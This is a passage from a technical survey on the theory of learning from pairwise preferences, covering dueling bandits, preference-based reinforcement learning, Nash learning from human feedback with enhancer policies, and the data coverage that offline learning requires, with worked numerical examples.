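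With more actions, the learner must also find out which ones the equilibrium uses. Maiti and colleagues show that when one player has three actions and the other has two, this alone can take about 1/Δ_g² samples, where Δ_g measures how close an unused action is to entering the equilibrium. They left larger games open, partly because the number of actions the equilibrium uses is then unknown. A preference game with two responses always has a pure equilibrium, so the smallest cyclic one has three responses on each side, and their exact results don't cover it.

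## Reducing preference-based reinforcement learning to known problems, 2022 to 2023

In a dueling bandit, each outcome depends on a single choice. A robot or a game-playing program makes many choices in a row, and a rater judges the whole run. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees one of S states and picks one of A actions, and the environment moves to a random next state whose distribution depends on the current state and action. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. In ordinary reinforcement learning the learner also receives a numerical reward at each step, but in the preference-based version it sees no rewards and can only ask which of two trajectories a rater prefers.

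The learner therefore has to find out both how the environment responds to its actions and what raters prefer, and it can ask raters only about trajectories it has produced.

### Efficient in data but not in computation

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first regret bound for this problem that covers general classes of environments and preference functions. Earlier bounds assumed a small, finite environment. The paper's algorithm, PbOP, fits the environment and the preference function by least squares and tracks the uncertainty of each fit. In each episode, it lists every policy that, given this uncertainty, might win at least half the time against every other policy. It then runs the two policies on the list whose comparison is most uncertain.

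Write d_tr and d_pref for the eluder dimensions of the classes of transition models and preference functions, and N_tr and N_pref for the sizes of the classes. PbOP's regret over T episodes is, up to logarithms,

√(d_tr·H·T·log N_tr) + √(d_pref·T·log N_pref).

For linear classes, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of √H and logarithms. The proof turns any preference learner into a learner for a problem with a yes-or-no reward at the end of each episode. The new learner runs two trajectories, declares the one with reward 1 the winner, and flips a coin for ties. The hard cases therefore have an underlying reward, as they do in dueling bandits.

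PbOP is impractical because it searches over all policies that can depend on the full history. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are about 700,000 possible histories, and a policy must choose an action for each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient, and Wang and colleagues point out that it is inefficient even in small finite environments.

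The regret bound also compares each policy only with a Nash policy. In the A–B–C example, always playing A ties with the Nash policy, so a learner could play A forever with zero regret even though C beats A 60% of the time. Low regret of this kind does not guarantee that the learner's policies, or their average, are close to Nash.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues ask whether existing algorithms for reward-based learning can be used to learn from preferences. They first assume that each trajectory τ has a hidden reward r(τ) and that P(τ beats τ′) = σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)) for a known increasing function σ, called the link function. A logistic σ gives the Bradley-Terry model.

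Their preference-to-reward interface sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the rater. The algorithm sends it trajectories and gets back numbers to use as rewards. The interface begins with a confidence set that contains every candidate reward function, and it runs a random policy once to obtain a fixed comparison trajectory τ₀. When the algorithm sends a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

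1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. Otherwise it checks how far the candidates in the confidence set disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they differ by less than a tolerance 2ε₀, it returns the value that any one of them gives, without asking the rater.
3. If they differ by more, it asks the rater to compare τ with τ₀ m times. The label is the reward difference x for which σ(x) comes closest to the observed win rate.
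4. It then drops every candidate whose squared errors on the labels from step 3 add up to more than ε₀²/4.

All labels are relative to τ₀, which shifts every reward by the same constant and so leaves the best policy unchanged.

The eluder dimension limits how many trajectories the interface must ask the rater about. The interface asks about a trajectory τ only when some remaining candidate reward function fits all the earlier labels but is wrong about τ by more than ε₀. This can happen for at most d trajectories, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, allowing for a constant shift. Each trajectory requires m comparisons, where m is of order d·log(d/δ)/(α²ε₀²) and α is the smallest slope of σ. The bound depends on α because step 3 converts a win rate into a reward, which divides any error by the slope. The total number of comparisons is of order d²/(α²ε₀²), up to logarithmic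 factors.

Using the interface takes no more episodes than learning from visible rewards, as long as the algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards. In a tabular environment, which has finitely many states and actions and no further structure, errors of order ε/H are harmless. If raters compare single steps, the interface combined with a standard tabular algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best total reward in about H³SA/ε² episodes, using about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

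That second figure is larger than necessary. The general proof needs very accurate labels because errors on one trajectory can mislead the learner about others. In a tabular environment, each of the SA state–action pairs has its own reward, so it is enough to compare each pair with a fixed one about H²/(α²ε²) times. The total is then H²SA/(α²ε²) comparisons, which is 40 times fewer than the second figure when there are ten states and four actions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra comparisons come from treating the algorithm as a black box. When they built preferences directly into one algorithm for whole trajectories, the dependence on d fell from cubic to linear.

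The interface leaves exploration to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Two other designs are more obvious, but both have drawbacks. Asking the rater about every trajectory makes human work grow with the number of episodes and stops training after each episode to wait for an answer. The other design learns the entire reward function before training starts. Without a good dataset, this requires exploring the environment thoroughly first, which is at least as hard as the original problem.

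### When comparisons do not determine the best policy

The interface requires a known σ whose slope stays above zero. Wang and colleagues show with two small examples that these requirements are not just a convenience for the proof.

In the first, σ is unknown. An agent makes one choice, which leads to one of three final states. Raters prefer s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80% and s₁ to s₃ 90.3%. A logistic link with rewards 0.847, 0 and −1.386 explains these figures. So does a link that has slope 1 up to a reward difference of 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond it, with rewards 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Action b always leads to s₂, while action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. Under the logistic rewards a is worth −0.024 and b is worth 0, so b is better. Under the other rewards a is worth 0.005, so a is better. More comparisons can't settle the matter, because both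 explanations predict the same win rates. (The paper prints the two probabilities for a the other way round, which would make b better in both cases.)

In the second example, raters always choose the state with the higher reward, however small the difference, so σ is a step with no slope on either side. They always prefer s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these preferences, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. If a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, it is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second, while b is worth 0 under both.

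A learner that seeks a Nash policy avoids the problem because the Nash policy depends only on win rates. In the first example, a beats b 50.5% of the time, so a is the Nash choice whichever link is correct. In the second, they tie, so every policy is Nash. But win rates don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. If the logistic link is correct in the first example, the Nash policy picks the action with the lower average reward. This happens only because the outcome of a is random. Wang and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment the reward-maximising policy is also a Nash policy.

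### A game on two copies of the environment

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues turn the search for a Nash policy into a two-player game. Each player acts only in their own copy of the environment. When both episodes end, the first player receives P(τ beats τ′) for the two trajectories and the second receives 1 − P(τ beats τ′). Each player's policy may depend only on the history of that player's copy.

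Without this restriction, a player could wait for the other to commit and then respond. In the A–B–C game, a player who sees the opponent's answer can win 60% of the time against A, 90% against B and 70% against C. No policy in the original environment can do this, because a policy never sees its opponent's trajectory. With the restriction, each player's options are exactly the policies of the original environment, and the payoff is the win rate. An equilibrium of the restricted game is therefore an equilibrium of the preference game, and each player's policy in it is a von Neumann winner. The paper gives two ways to find one.

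The simpler way works when raters look only at the final state, as they might when judging whether a robot has cleaned a kitchen. Each player runs an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are fixed but the rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. After each episode, the rater compares the players' final states. The winner gets reward 1 at its last step and the loser gets 0. This is sparring, except that the learners act over many steps.

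These algorithms usually guarantee low regret only against policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. That is enough here because, when preferences depend only on the final state, some policy of this kind is always a best response.

If each learner's regret over K episodes is at most b·K^(1−c), then (4b/ε)^(1/c) episodes are enough to bring the duality gap down to ε, by much the same argument as for sparring. Wang and colleagues plug in two existing algorithms:

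- In a tabular environment, regret of √(S²AH³K) gives about S²AH³/ε² episodes.
- In a linear MDP, whose transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action, regret of dH²·K^(6/7) gives about d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷.

Each episode uses one comparison, so the same figures bound the number of comparisons. Halving ε multiplies the tabular bound by 4 and the linear bound by 128.

The output is an average of K policies, but in the tabular case a single policy can replace it. The learner runs the average policy for about SA/ε² more episodes (ignoring factors of H) and records how often that policy takes each action in each state at each step. The single policy then plays the actions with those frequencies. These episodes need no labels, and the duality gap at most doubles.

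When raters judge the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The learner keeps every pair of a transition model and a preference function that explains the data nearly as well as the best pair. Each round has three steps:

1. Over all remaining pairs and all policies, find the combination that gives a policy the highest worst-case win rate, and adopt that policy.
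2. Over all remaining pairs and all opponents, find the combination that makes this policy's win rate lowest.
3. Run the policy and the opponent, ask the rater to compare their trajectories, run some further episodes to learn the transitions, and drop the pairs that no longer fit.

With high probability the true pair is never dropped. The worst-case win rate found in step 1 is then at least 1/2, and the policy's true worst case is no lower than the win rate found in step 2. The policy's suboptimality is therefore at most the difference between an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the same match, and the learner goes on to play that match. The errors that determine its regret are thus errors on comparisons it actually makes, and the eluder dimension bounds their sum. The number of samples is of order

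(d_tr·n·log N_tr + d_pref·log N_pref)/ε²,

where n is the number of exploration policies per round and d_tr is now a related dimension for transition models. Steps 1 and 2 search over all candidate models and all history-dependent policies, so this result, like PbOP, is about how much data is needed and doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

### Comparison with the rates for visible rewards

| Problem | Episodes | Comparisons |
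|---|---|---|
| Tabular, visible rewards | H³SA/ε² | none |
| Tabular, hidden reward, through the interface | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| Tabular, general preferences over final states | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Linear, general preferences over final states | d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ | d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ |

In the tabular case, the bound for general preferences is larger by a factor of S as written, but ε has different meanings in these rows. A total reward can be as large as H, while a duality gap is at most 1. If ε is a fraction of the possible range in both cases, the bound for visible rewards becomes HSA/ε², and the bound for general preferences is larger by a factor of S·H². Some of the H² is probably slack, since the adversarial algorithm's guarantee allows for a reward at every step and this game gives a reward only once.

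The additional factor of S and the exponent of 7 both come from the regret of the particular adversarial-MDP algorithm, not from a lower bound for general preferences. For linear MDPs with observed rewards, known algorithms need on the order of 1/ε² episodes, and an adversarial algorithm with regret of order √K would give the same rate for general preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning, though their upper bounds only support this conclusion and do not prove it.

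However, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learners that see only a total reward for each trajectory can need exponentially more samples than learners that see a reward at every step. Its algorithm for total rewards extends to preferences with the same statistical efficiency, so in that setting, replacing scores with comparisons adds little to the difficulty of learning from whole-trajectory feedback.

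### The slope of the link function

The factor 1/α² can be very large. If raters compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, reward differences are at most 1, so the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197 and 1/α² is about 26. If they compare whole trajectories whose rewards differ by up to 10, the slope can be as low as 0.000045 and 1/α² is about 485 million. Wang and colleagues conjectured that some local measure of the slope could replace α and reduce this exponential dependence on H.

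*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that one factor in an earlier bound for online preference training comes from converting between the Bradley-Terry model's logistic loss and squared error. This factor is specific to learning from comparisons and disappears if the learner sees rewards.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the exponential factor to comparisons with weak responses. Suppose the best response has reward 10, the learner's current favourite has 9, and the response it compares them with has 0. The best response beats the weak one 99.995% of the time and the favourite beats it 99.988% of the time. Separating these win rates by two standard errors takes about 110,000 comparisons for each. If the learner compares its favourite directly with the best response,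 which wins 73% of the time, about 15 comparisons are enough. The preference-to-reward interface has this problem because it compares everything with a trajectory from a random policy, and the problem gets worse as the learner improves.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore strengthens the opponent over about R stages, where R is the range of possible rewards. The opponent is fixed within each stage, and the policy learned in one stage becomes the opponent in the next. Within a stage, the learner is optimistic about its win rate against the opponent, whereas earlier methods were optimistic about its reward. Even a weak opponent lets the learner improve its reward by a constant amount, because any policy that almost always beats the opponent must be clearly better than it. After about R stages, the opponent is strong enough that the learner's responses no longer beat it by a wide margin. If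 a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall from the best reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate, so the exponential factor no longer appears.

The resulting bound is of order d·R⁷·log N/ε² comparisons for N candidate reward functions, assuming win rates are linear in d features. Ignoring constants, R⁷ exceeds e^R when the range R is between about 2 and 21, so the improvement is clear only for very lopsided preferences.

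In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model standing in for human raters, SE-POPO's advantage was small. Its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which trains directly on comparisons without an exploration bonus. In a more informative test of the opponent's role, the researchers ran iterative DPO twice, drawing the second response from the current model in one run and from the starting model in the other. After two iterations, the trained models beat the starting model about equally often, 87.0% and 86.8% of the time. After three, the win rate was 91.2% with the current model as opponent and 89.4% with the starting model, which fits the claim that a learner gains little from an opponent it already beats.

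Solving the preference game also avoids the exponential factor. Under Bradley-Terry with R at least 1, a response's shortfall in reward is at most 4.4R times its shortfall in win rate against the best response. For a single prompt with K responses, any policy within ε/(4.4R) of Nash is therefore within ε of the best reward. Sparring with Exp3 finds such a policy in about 39R²·K·log K/ε² comparisons on average, without estimating a reward. However, it has to learn about each response separately, while SE-POPO can generalise across responses.

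SE-POPO handles only single responses under Bradley-Terry, so it doesn't settle the question for trajectories. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, gave a √T regret bound for trajectory preferences with general function classes. For linear MDPs it is of order

dH√T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. If κ is the smallest slope of the link function, as in much of the bandit literature, then a reward range of 10 makes 1/κ about 22,000, while H^(3/2) is only 32 for ten steps. Mao and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than rewards. Their bound supports this as far as d and T are concerned, but on that reading of κ it leaves the exponential dependence on the reward range in place.

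### One learner playing against itself

Wang and colleagues also left open whether an ordinary single-player reinforcement learning problem could yield a Nash policy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single learner is enough to find one.

The proof starts with two copies of the same no-regret algorithm, both beginning from the same policy. Each copy's payoff for a trajectory is its expected margin over the other copy's policy. While the two policies are identical, each trajectory earns the same payoff for both copies, so they make the same update and stay identical in every round. If the algorithm is randomised, both copies use the same random draws. A single learner can therefore train against its own current policy. After T rounds, its average policy has a duality gap of at most 2·Regret/T, with payoffs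 on a scale from −1 to 1. This avoids keeping a second model in memory, but each comparison still needs two trajectories.

The remaining problem has one player, but it is not standard reinforcement learning because a trajectory's reward is its margin over the learner's current policy, so every policy update changes the reward. In the A–B–C game, a learner that treated the reward as fixed and solved each round's problem completely would switch from "always A" to C, then to B, then back to A. The average of this cycle plays each response a third of the time and loses to A 60% of the time. The learner needs an algorithm that works with changing rewards, usually by changing the policy in small steps.

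For multi-step problems, Swamy and colleagues prove a duality gap of at most 8H√(log A/T), on the same −1 to 1 scale. The bound does not depend on the number of states because T counts updates that use exact win rates and exact values for every history, so the learner does not need to explore. They also prove a rate of 1/√T when the learner sees only one comparison per round. This result is for a finite set of policies, each of which must keep some chance of being tried.

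In practice they keep a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories, reward each new trajectory by the share of the queue it beats, and divide that reward equally among its steps. This is easy when a program supplies the preferences, but with human raters it could require up to 100 judgments for each new trajectory. In tests with three options and cyclic preferences, the method came very close to the exact Nash policy, while a policy trained alongside a reward model typically settled on a single option. On simulated control tasks with a true reward, self-play matched or beat the reward model. When the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks because it had no fitted model to average out the noise.

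## Online learning with a second policy that seeks out uncertainty, 2024

The general-preference algorithms that Wang, Liu and Jin proposed in 2023 update the policy after every comparison and don't penalise it for moving away from the reference policy. In language-model training, however, each update is an expensive training run, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave the first learnability results for the KL-regularised game, both for fixed datasets and for online learning in batches, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which they later revised and retitled *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. The revised online algorithm uses a main policy, which is the one to deploy, and a second policy, called the enhancer, which supplies opponents that reveal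 where the main policy might lose.

### Why the opponent does the exploring

An ordinary bandit learner explores by trying options whose reward is uncertain. In a preference game, a response has no reward of its own, only win rates against other responses, so the learner can be uncertain only about pairs. It also knows in advance how well the best policy can do. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that, for their class of games, the value is 1/2 whatever the estimated preferences are, because the game is symmetric. The learner doesn't know how badly its current policy does against its strongest opponent, and it can find out only by playing opponents that might be the strongest.

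Take the A–B–C game, where C beats A 60% of the time. Suppose a learner knows that A beats B but has compared A with C only 20 times. There is about a 13% chance that A won more than half of those comparisons. In that case, the learner estimates that A beats both B and C, and without a KL penalty its Nash policy is to always play A. If it draws both responses from that policy, it compares A with A forever and never corrects the mistake. It can keep drawing one response from that policy and still correct the mistake if it draws the other from an opponent policy that sometimes plays C.

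### The algorithm

Each of the T rounds has five steps:

1. Fit a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
2. Call the minimax oracle to get the Nash policy π̂ of the KL-regularised game under P̂. This is the main policy.
3. Form the set of plausible opponents, which contains every policy π′ with β·KL(π′ ‖ π̂) ≤ w(π̂, π′), where w is a confidence width.
4. Choose the plausible opponent with the largest width as the enhancer.
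5. For each of m new prompts, draw one response from the main policy and one from the enhancer, and ask the preference oracle which is better.

The confidence width bounds the error in the fitted win rate of one policy against another. It is defined as

w(π, π′) = c · max over P in 𝒫 of |P(π beats π′) − P̂(π beats π′)| / √(λ + S(P)/m),

where S(P) adds up the squared differences between P and P̂ over all past comparisons, and c and λ are constants that shrink as the batches grow. The ratio is the one used in the eluder dimension, applied to policies instead of single responses.

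The condition in step 3 compares an opponent's penalty for moving away from π̂ with its possible gain. According to the fitted preferences, the opponent loses β times its KL divergence from π̂, so it can do better than π̂ only if the fit is wrong by at least that much. Suppose β = 0.1 and the main policy π̂ plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.434, 0.148 and 0.418, the equilibrium for a uniform reference. "Always A" loses 0.1 × log(1/0.434), or 0.083, and "always B" loses 0.191. Once the learner has estimated its win rate against B to within 0.19, it can rule out "always B" as an opponent. The set of remaining opponents shrinks around the main policy as the data accumulate.

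In the main text of the revised paper, the enhancer maximises the width over all policies, while in an appendix it maximises the width over only the plausible set. Both versions have the same guarantee for the main policy, but restricting the enhancer to the plausible set also keeps it from being a very poor policy. Ye and colleagues show that if no policy's log-ratio to the reference exceeds a constant, the enhancer's suboptimality is of order √ε in the round where the main policy's is at most ε. This is useful if the comparisons come from live users, who also see the enhancer's answers.

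### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that the class 𝒫 is finite and contains the true preference function, that prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the learner can carry out every step exactly. Its complexity measure is the eluder coefficient d, the summed form of the eluder dimension applied to pairs of policies.

Suppose the number of rounds T is the smallest integer that is at least 2d, and each batch contains m = 18·T·L/ε² comparisons, where L = log(2T|𝒫|/δ). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the T main policies has a one-sided suboptimality of at most ε in the regularised game.

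The main step of the proof is short. Let π† be the true best reply to the main policy π̂, and let Ĵ be the game's payoff computed from P̂ instead of P. Since π̂ is the Nash policy under P̂, it is its own best reply there. The derivation of the equilibrium formula showed that a KL-regularised objective falls below its maximum by exactly β times the KL divergence from the maximiser. Hence, for every opponent π′,

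Ĵ(π̂, π′) = 1/2 + β·KL(π′ ‖ π̂).

The penalties are the same in J and Ĵ, so the two payoffs differ only in the win rate. Setting π′ = π† and rearranging gives

1/2 − J(π̂, π†) = [P̂(π̂ beats π†) − P(π̂ beats π†)] − β·KL(π† ‖ π̂).

The left-hand side is the main policy's suboptimality. It can't be negative, so β·KL(π† ‖ π̂) is at most the error in brackets, which is at most w(π̂, π†). The true best reply therefore belongs to the plausible set. Dropping the KL term shows that the suboptimality is also at most w(π̂, π†). The enhancer maximises the width over this set, so its width is at least w(π̂, π†). The main policy's exploitability is therefore at most the learner's uncertainty about its next match.

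This uncertainty must become small in at least one round. By the definition of the eluder coefficient, the squared uncertainties of the T matches, each capped at 1 and measured before multiplying by c, add up to at most d. Since T is at least 2d, their average is at most 1/2, so at least one round has a value of at most 1/2. In that round, the error on the new match is of the same order as the error on past data, and the batch size is large enough to keep it at most ε.

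The theorem doesn't identify the good round. Ye and colleagues suggest choosing among the T policies with a validation set, but its held-out comparisons may not include the opponent that exploits a given policy. Returning the policy from the round with the smallest enhancer width is safer, because the proof uses that width to bound the policy's suboptimality directly.

### From one good policy to √T regret

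The algorithm needs T·m = 18·T²·L/ε² comparisons in total, or about 72·d²·L/ε². With a million candidate functions, d = 10, and δ and ε both at 0.05, that is 20 rounds of about 3 million comparisons each, or 59 million in all. The number of policy updates is small, as Ye and colleagues intended, but the algorithm needs about 2,000 times as many labels as InstructGPT used.

One factor of T in the batch size looks avoidable. The maximum-likelihood bound limits the total squared error over all past comparisons, but the proof applies that limit to each batch separately. Removing this factor would bring the total number of comparisons to order d·L/ε², or about 3 million in the example with the same constant. The preference term in the 2023 bound of Wang, Liu and Jin, whose game has no KL penalty, is of the same order.

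Wu and colleagues cite the result as implying a regret of order √T. The theorem alone does not imply this, because it guarantees only one good policy, and the others may be poor. A learner that ran the algorithm once and then committed to its output would have regret of order T^(2/3), like the explore-first methods of Dudík and colleagues.

The √T rate comes from applying the proof to every round. With m = 1, the learner makes one comparison per round, and each round's suboptimality is still at most the width of the match played in it. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the theory of eluder dimension then bounds the sum of these widths by about √(T·d·log(|𝒫|T/δ)). Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives a sample complexity of order d·log(|𝒫|T/δ)/ε². In the example, this is roughly 110,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, but the policy must be updated after each one.

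This regret counts only the main policy's shortfall. Lee and colleagues call this the standard measure in this literature and justify it by saying that only the main policy will be deployed. In the original dueling-bandit problem, by contrast, users saw the results of both options, so a poor opponent also made their results worse.

Neither bound contains β, because the proof drops the term −β·KL(π† ‖ π̂). The rate is therefore the same as for a game with no penalty, even though the penalty makes the game easier to learn. Wu and colleagues later used the penalty to reduce the regret to order log T without an enhancer.

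### What the first version did differently

In the first version, the main policy was also optimistic. It was the equilibrium of a game in which uncertain pairs received a bonus, and the enhancer then approximated the best reply to that policy. The revision drops the bonus for the main policy, and its acknowledgments mention a technical gap in the earlier version.

The first version also used a different payoff, the log-odds of winning. This suits Bradley-Terry preferences but is harder to learn, because a comparison gives little information about the log-odds when one response nearly always wins. If all log-odds lie between −B and B, the batch size in the first version contains the factor 4e^(2B)(1 + e^(−B))³. For B = 5, which allows win rates up to 99.3%, this factor is about 90,000.

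The revised batch size has no such factor because the analysis measures errors in win rates, but an exponential can still enter through the eluder coefficient. For Bradley-Terry models with linear rewards, the paper's bound on the squared uncertainty includes (1 + e^B)², which is about 22,000 at B = 5. The bound may be loose, but SE-POPO later removed the same kind of dependence on the reward range for reward-based learning.

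### Replacing the two steps that nobody can compute

Two steps of the algorithm are infeasible for a language model. The minimax oracle has to find an exact equilibrium over all policies, and the enhancer has to search over policies, with a search over preference functions nested inside. For linear models, the inner search reduces to a simple formula based on the features of past comparisons, but neural networks have no such formula.

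In place of the minimax oracle, Ye and colleagues used self-play with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a loss that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each labelled pair, IPO looks at log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)) for both responses and trains the model to make the winner's value exceed the loser's by 1/(2β). The labels are noisy and may be cyclic, so no model can achieve this for every pair, and the squared loss settles on an average. When both responses come from the current model, the fitted difference between y and y′ is

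[P(y beats π | x) − P(y′ beats π | x)]/β.

The equilibrium formula gives the same difference for the regularised Nash policy π⋆, with π⋆ in place of π. So if self-play with IPO converges, it converges to the Nash policy, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

For the enhancer, they sampled several responses and chose one by tournament. This keeps the enhancer fairly close to the current model, because with n samples no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of n. The KL divergence is therefore at most log n, or about 2.1 for eight samples.

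However, a tournament selects responses that the judge prefers, while the theoretical enhancer selects responses whose win rates are uncertain. If the judge is a fitted model that wrongly rates a response as poor, the response keeps losing and the error persists. A tournament also can't choose a response that the model didn't sample. If the model produces a particular response one time in a thousand, a set of eight samples includes it only 0.8% of the time.

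Cycles cause a further problem because the order of matches can decide the tournament winner. Suppose the judge always picks the likelier winner in the A–B–C game. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, so C wins the tournament. If B meets C first, A wins the tournament, and if A meets C first, B does. The tournament winner therefore doesn't indicate the best reply to the current policy.

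### Experiments with a simulated rater

Ye and colleagues could not afford human raters or a commercial model as the preference oracle, so they trained their own preference model based on LLaMA3-8B. It takes a prompt and two responses together and predicts which response is better, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately.

The training data contained about 700,000 pairs from public datasets covering areas such as helpfulness, safety and reasoning. Many prompts had more than two responses, so the researchers included several pairs from these prompts to improve coverage. They took at most five pairs per prompt from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, and only those in which one response's score was more than twice the other's.

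Ye and colleagues tested their preference models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. They report that the LLaMA3-8B model reached state-of-the-art accuracy, and they considered it stable enough to stand in for the oracle. They cite earlier work in which a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well as a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

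These results favour pairwise models as judges, but they are not evidence of cyclic preferences. Each RewardBench item labels one response as better, and in principle a reward function could get every item right by scoring that response higher. If pairwise models do judge better, a more likely explanation is that errors are easier to spot when two answers are compared side by side. That would be a good reason to use a pairwise model even if all preferences came from a reward function.

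The preference model then served as the true oracle for iterative training. In each round, the language model generated new responses, the oracle labelled them, and the next round of training used the labels. Ye and colleagues report that this was effective. They give no error bars, citing the computation and carbon emissions of repeated runs, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

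Iterative training gives the model new labels, draws responses from its current policy, and uses a tournament to choose which of them the oracle compares, so an improvement over training on fixed data could come from any of these changes. To test exploration, one would have to fix the number of labels and the training method and vary only how the second response is chosen, for instance by tournament, at random from the current model, or by disagreement among several fitted preference models. One would also have to train opponents to beat the final policy, because a high win rate against standard baselines doesn't show that a policy is close to Nash. The experiments used the tournament throughout, so the uncertainty-seeking enhancer remained theoretical. Nan and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with methods that build exploration into the training objective.

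## What a fixed dataset must contain, 2022 to 2024

Much preference training uses comparisons collected once, often with an earlier model. When preferences come from a reward, the data need to cover only the policy that the learner is meant to match, but with general preferences they must also cover comparisons between that policy and its possible opponents. No algorithm can avoid this requirement, and it is the most clearly proven difference between the two problems.

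### Pessimism when there is a reward

Optimism helps a learner that can test uncertain options. Such tests are impossible with fixed data, so theorists use the opposite principle, pessimism. The learner scores each policy by the lowest value that the data allow and picks the policy with the highest score.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example with four possible responses to one prompt. Suppose the dataset holds ten comparisons, and so 20 responses drawn from the reference policy. On average, a safe response with reward 0.5 makes up half of the draws, and two rare responses make up 5% each. One of the rare responses has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. A fourth response, with reward 0, makes up the remaining 40%.

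There is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both candidate reward functions then fit equally well, and a learner that maximises its fitted reward may give the bad response. A pessimistic learner assigns both rare responses their worst possible reward, 0, and gives the safe response. It may miss the best response, but it matches the best response that the data cover well.

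The general guarantee has the same form. Let C be the average of π(y|x)/ref(y|x) over responses drawn from a target policy π. In the example, C is 2 for "always safe" and 20 for always giving one of the rare responses. Huang and colleagues prove that about C/ε² comparisons are enough to come within ε of the target's reward, ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The bound depends only on the target's C, so it holds even if the data cover other policies badly.

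Their algorithm implements pessimism with a penalty. If a fitted reward model has mean squared error e on the data, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on another policy's responses is at most about √(C·e), where C is now computed for that policy. This bound is at most βC + e/(4β), so subtracting βC from the estimated reward cancels the part of the error that grows as the policy moves away from the data. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, C is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference, so the method amounts to chi-squared regularisation.

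The usual KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. If a policy gives 10% probability to a response that has probability e^(−50) under the reference, its KL divergence can be below 5 while C exceeds 10¹⁹.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β·log(π/ref) as the reward. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes this reward to β·(π/ref + log(π/ref)), which adds the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Suppose the learner in the example has settled on the wrong reward function. At β = 0.1, it gives the bad response 94% of the time with the KL penalty alone. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 26%, and the learner gives the safe response 72% of the time.

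Huang and colleagues also compared χPO and DPO on a summarisation task, with a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, the two methods had similar win rates against a baseline after one pass through the data, 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. At β = 0.005, they were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO after four passes.

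Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that, under Bradley-Terry rewards, DPO and IPO need data that cover every policy, because both methods limit drift from the reference policy only on responses in the data. If the reference gives only two of three possible responses, a DPO policy can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly, estimating each slightly too low, and put the leftover probability on the third. Its KL divergence from the reference is then infinite.

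RLHF with a separate reward model samples from the current policy during training, so its KL term penalizes this drift. If the reward model's outputs are bounded, the data need to cover only policies within a certain KL distance of the reference policy. Song and colleagues note that with explicit pessimism, covering the target policy alone can be enough, but that the known algorithm is impractical for language models. They conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't work with such limited coverage.

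Pessimism works with rewards because the learner can avoid responses missing from the data. It may miss a better response, but it still does as well as any policy the data cover. In a game, avoiding those responses isn't enough, because an opponent can still play them.

### Covering the equilibrium against every deviation

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, ask what data a learner needs in games where two players act at each of H steps, one to raise the total reward and the other to lower it. They compare three conditions. Single-strategy coverage requires the data to include every combination of state and actions that can occur when both players follow a Nash equilibrium. Unilateral coverage also requires those that can occur when one player follows it and the other plays any strategy. Uniform coverage requires every combination of state and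 actions.

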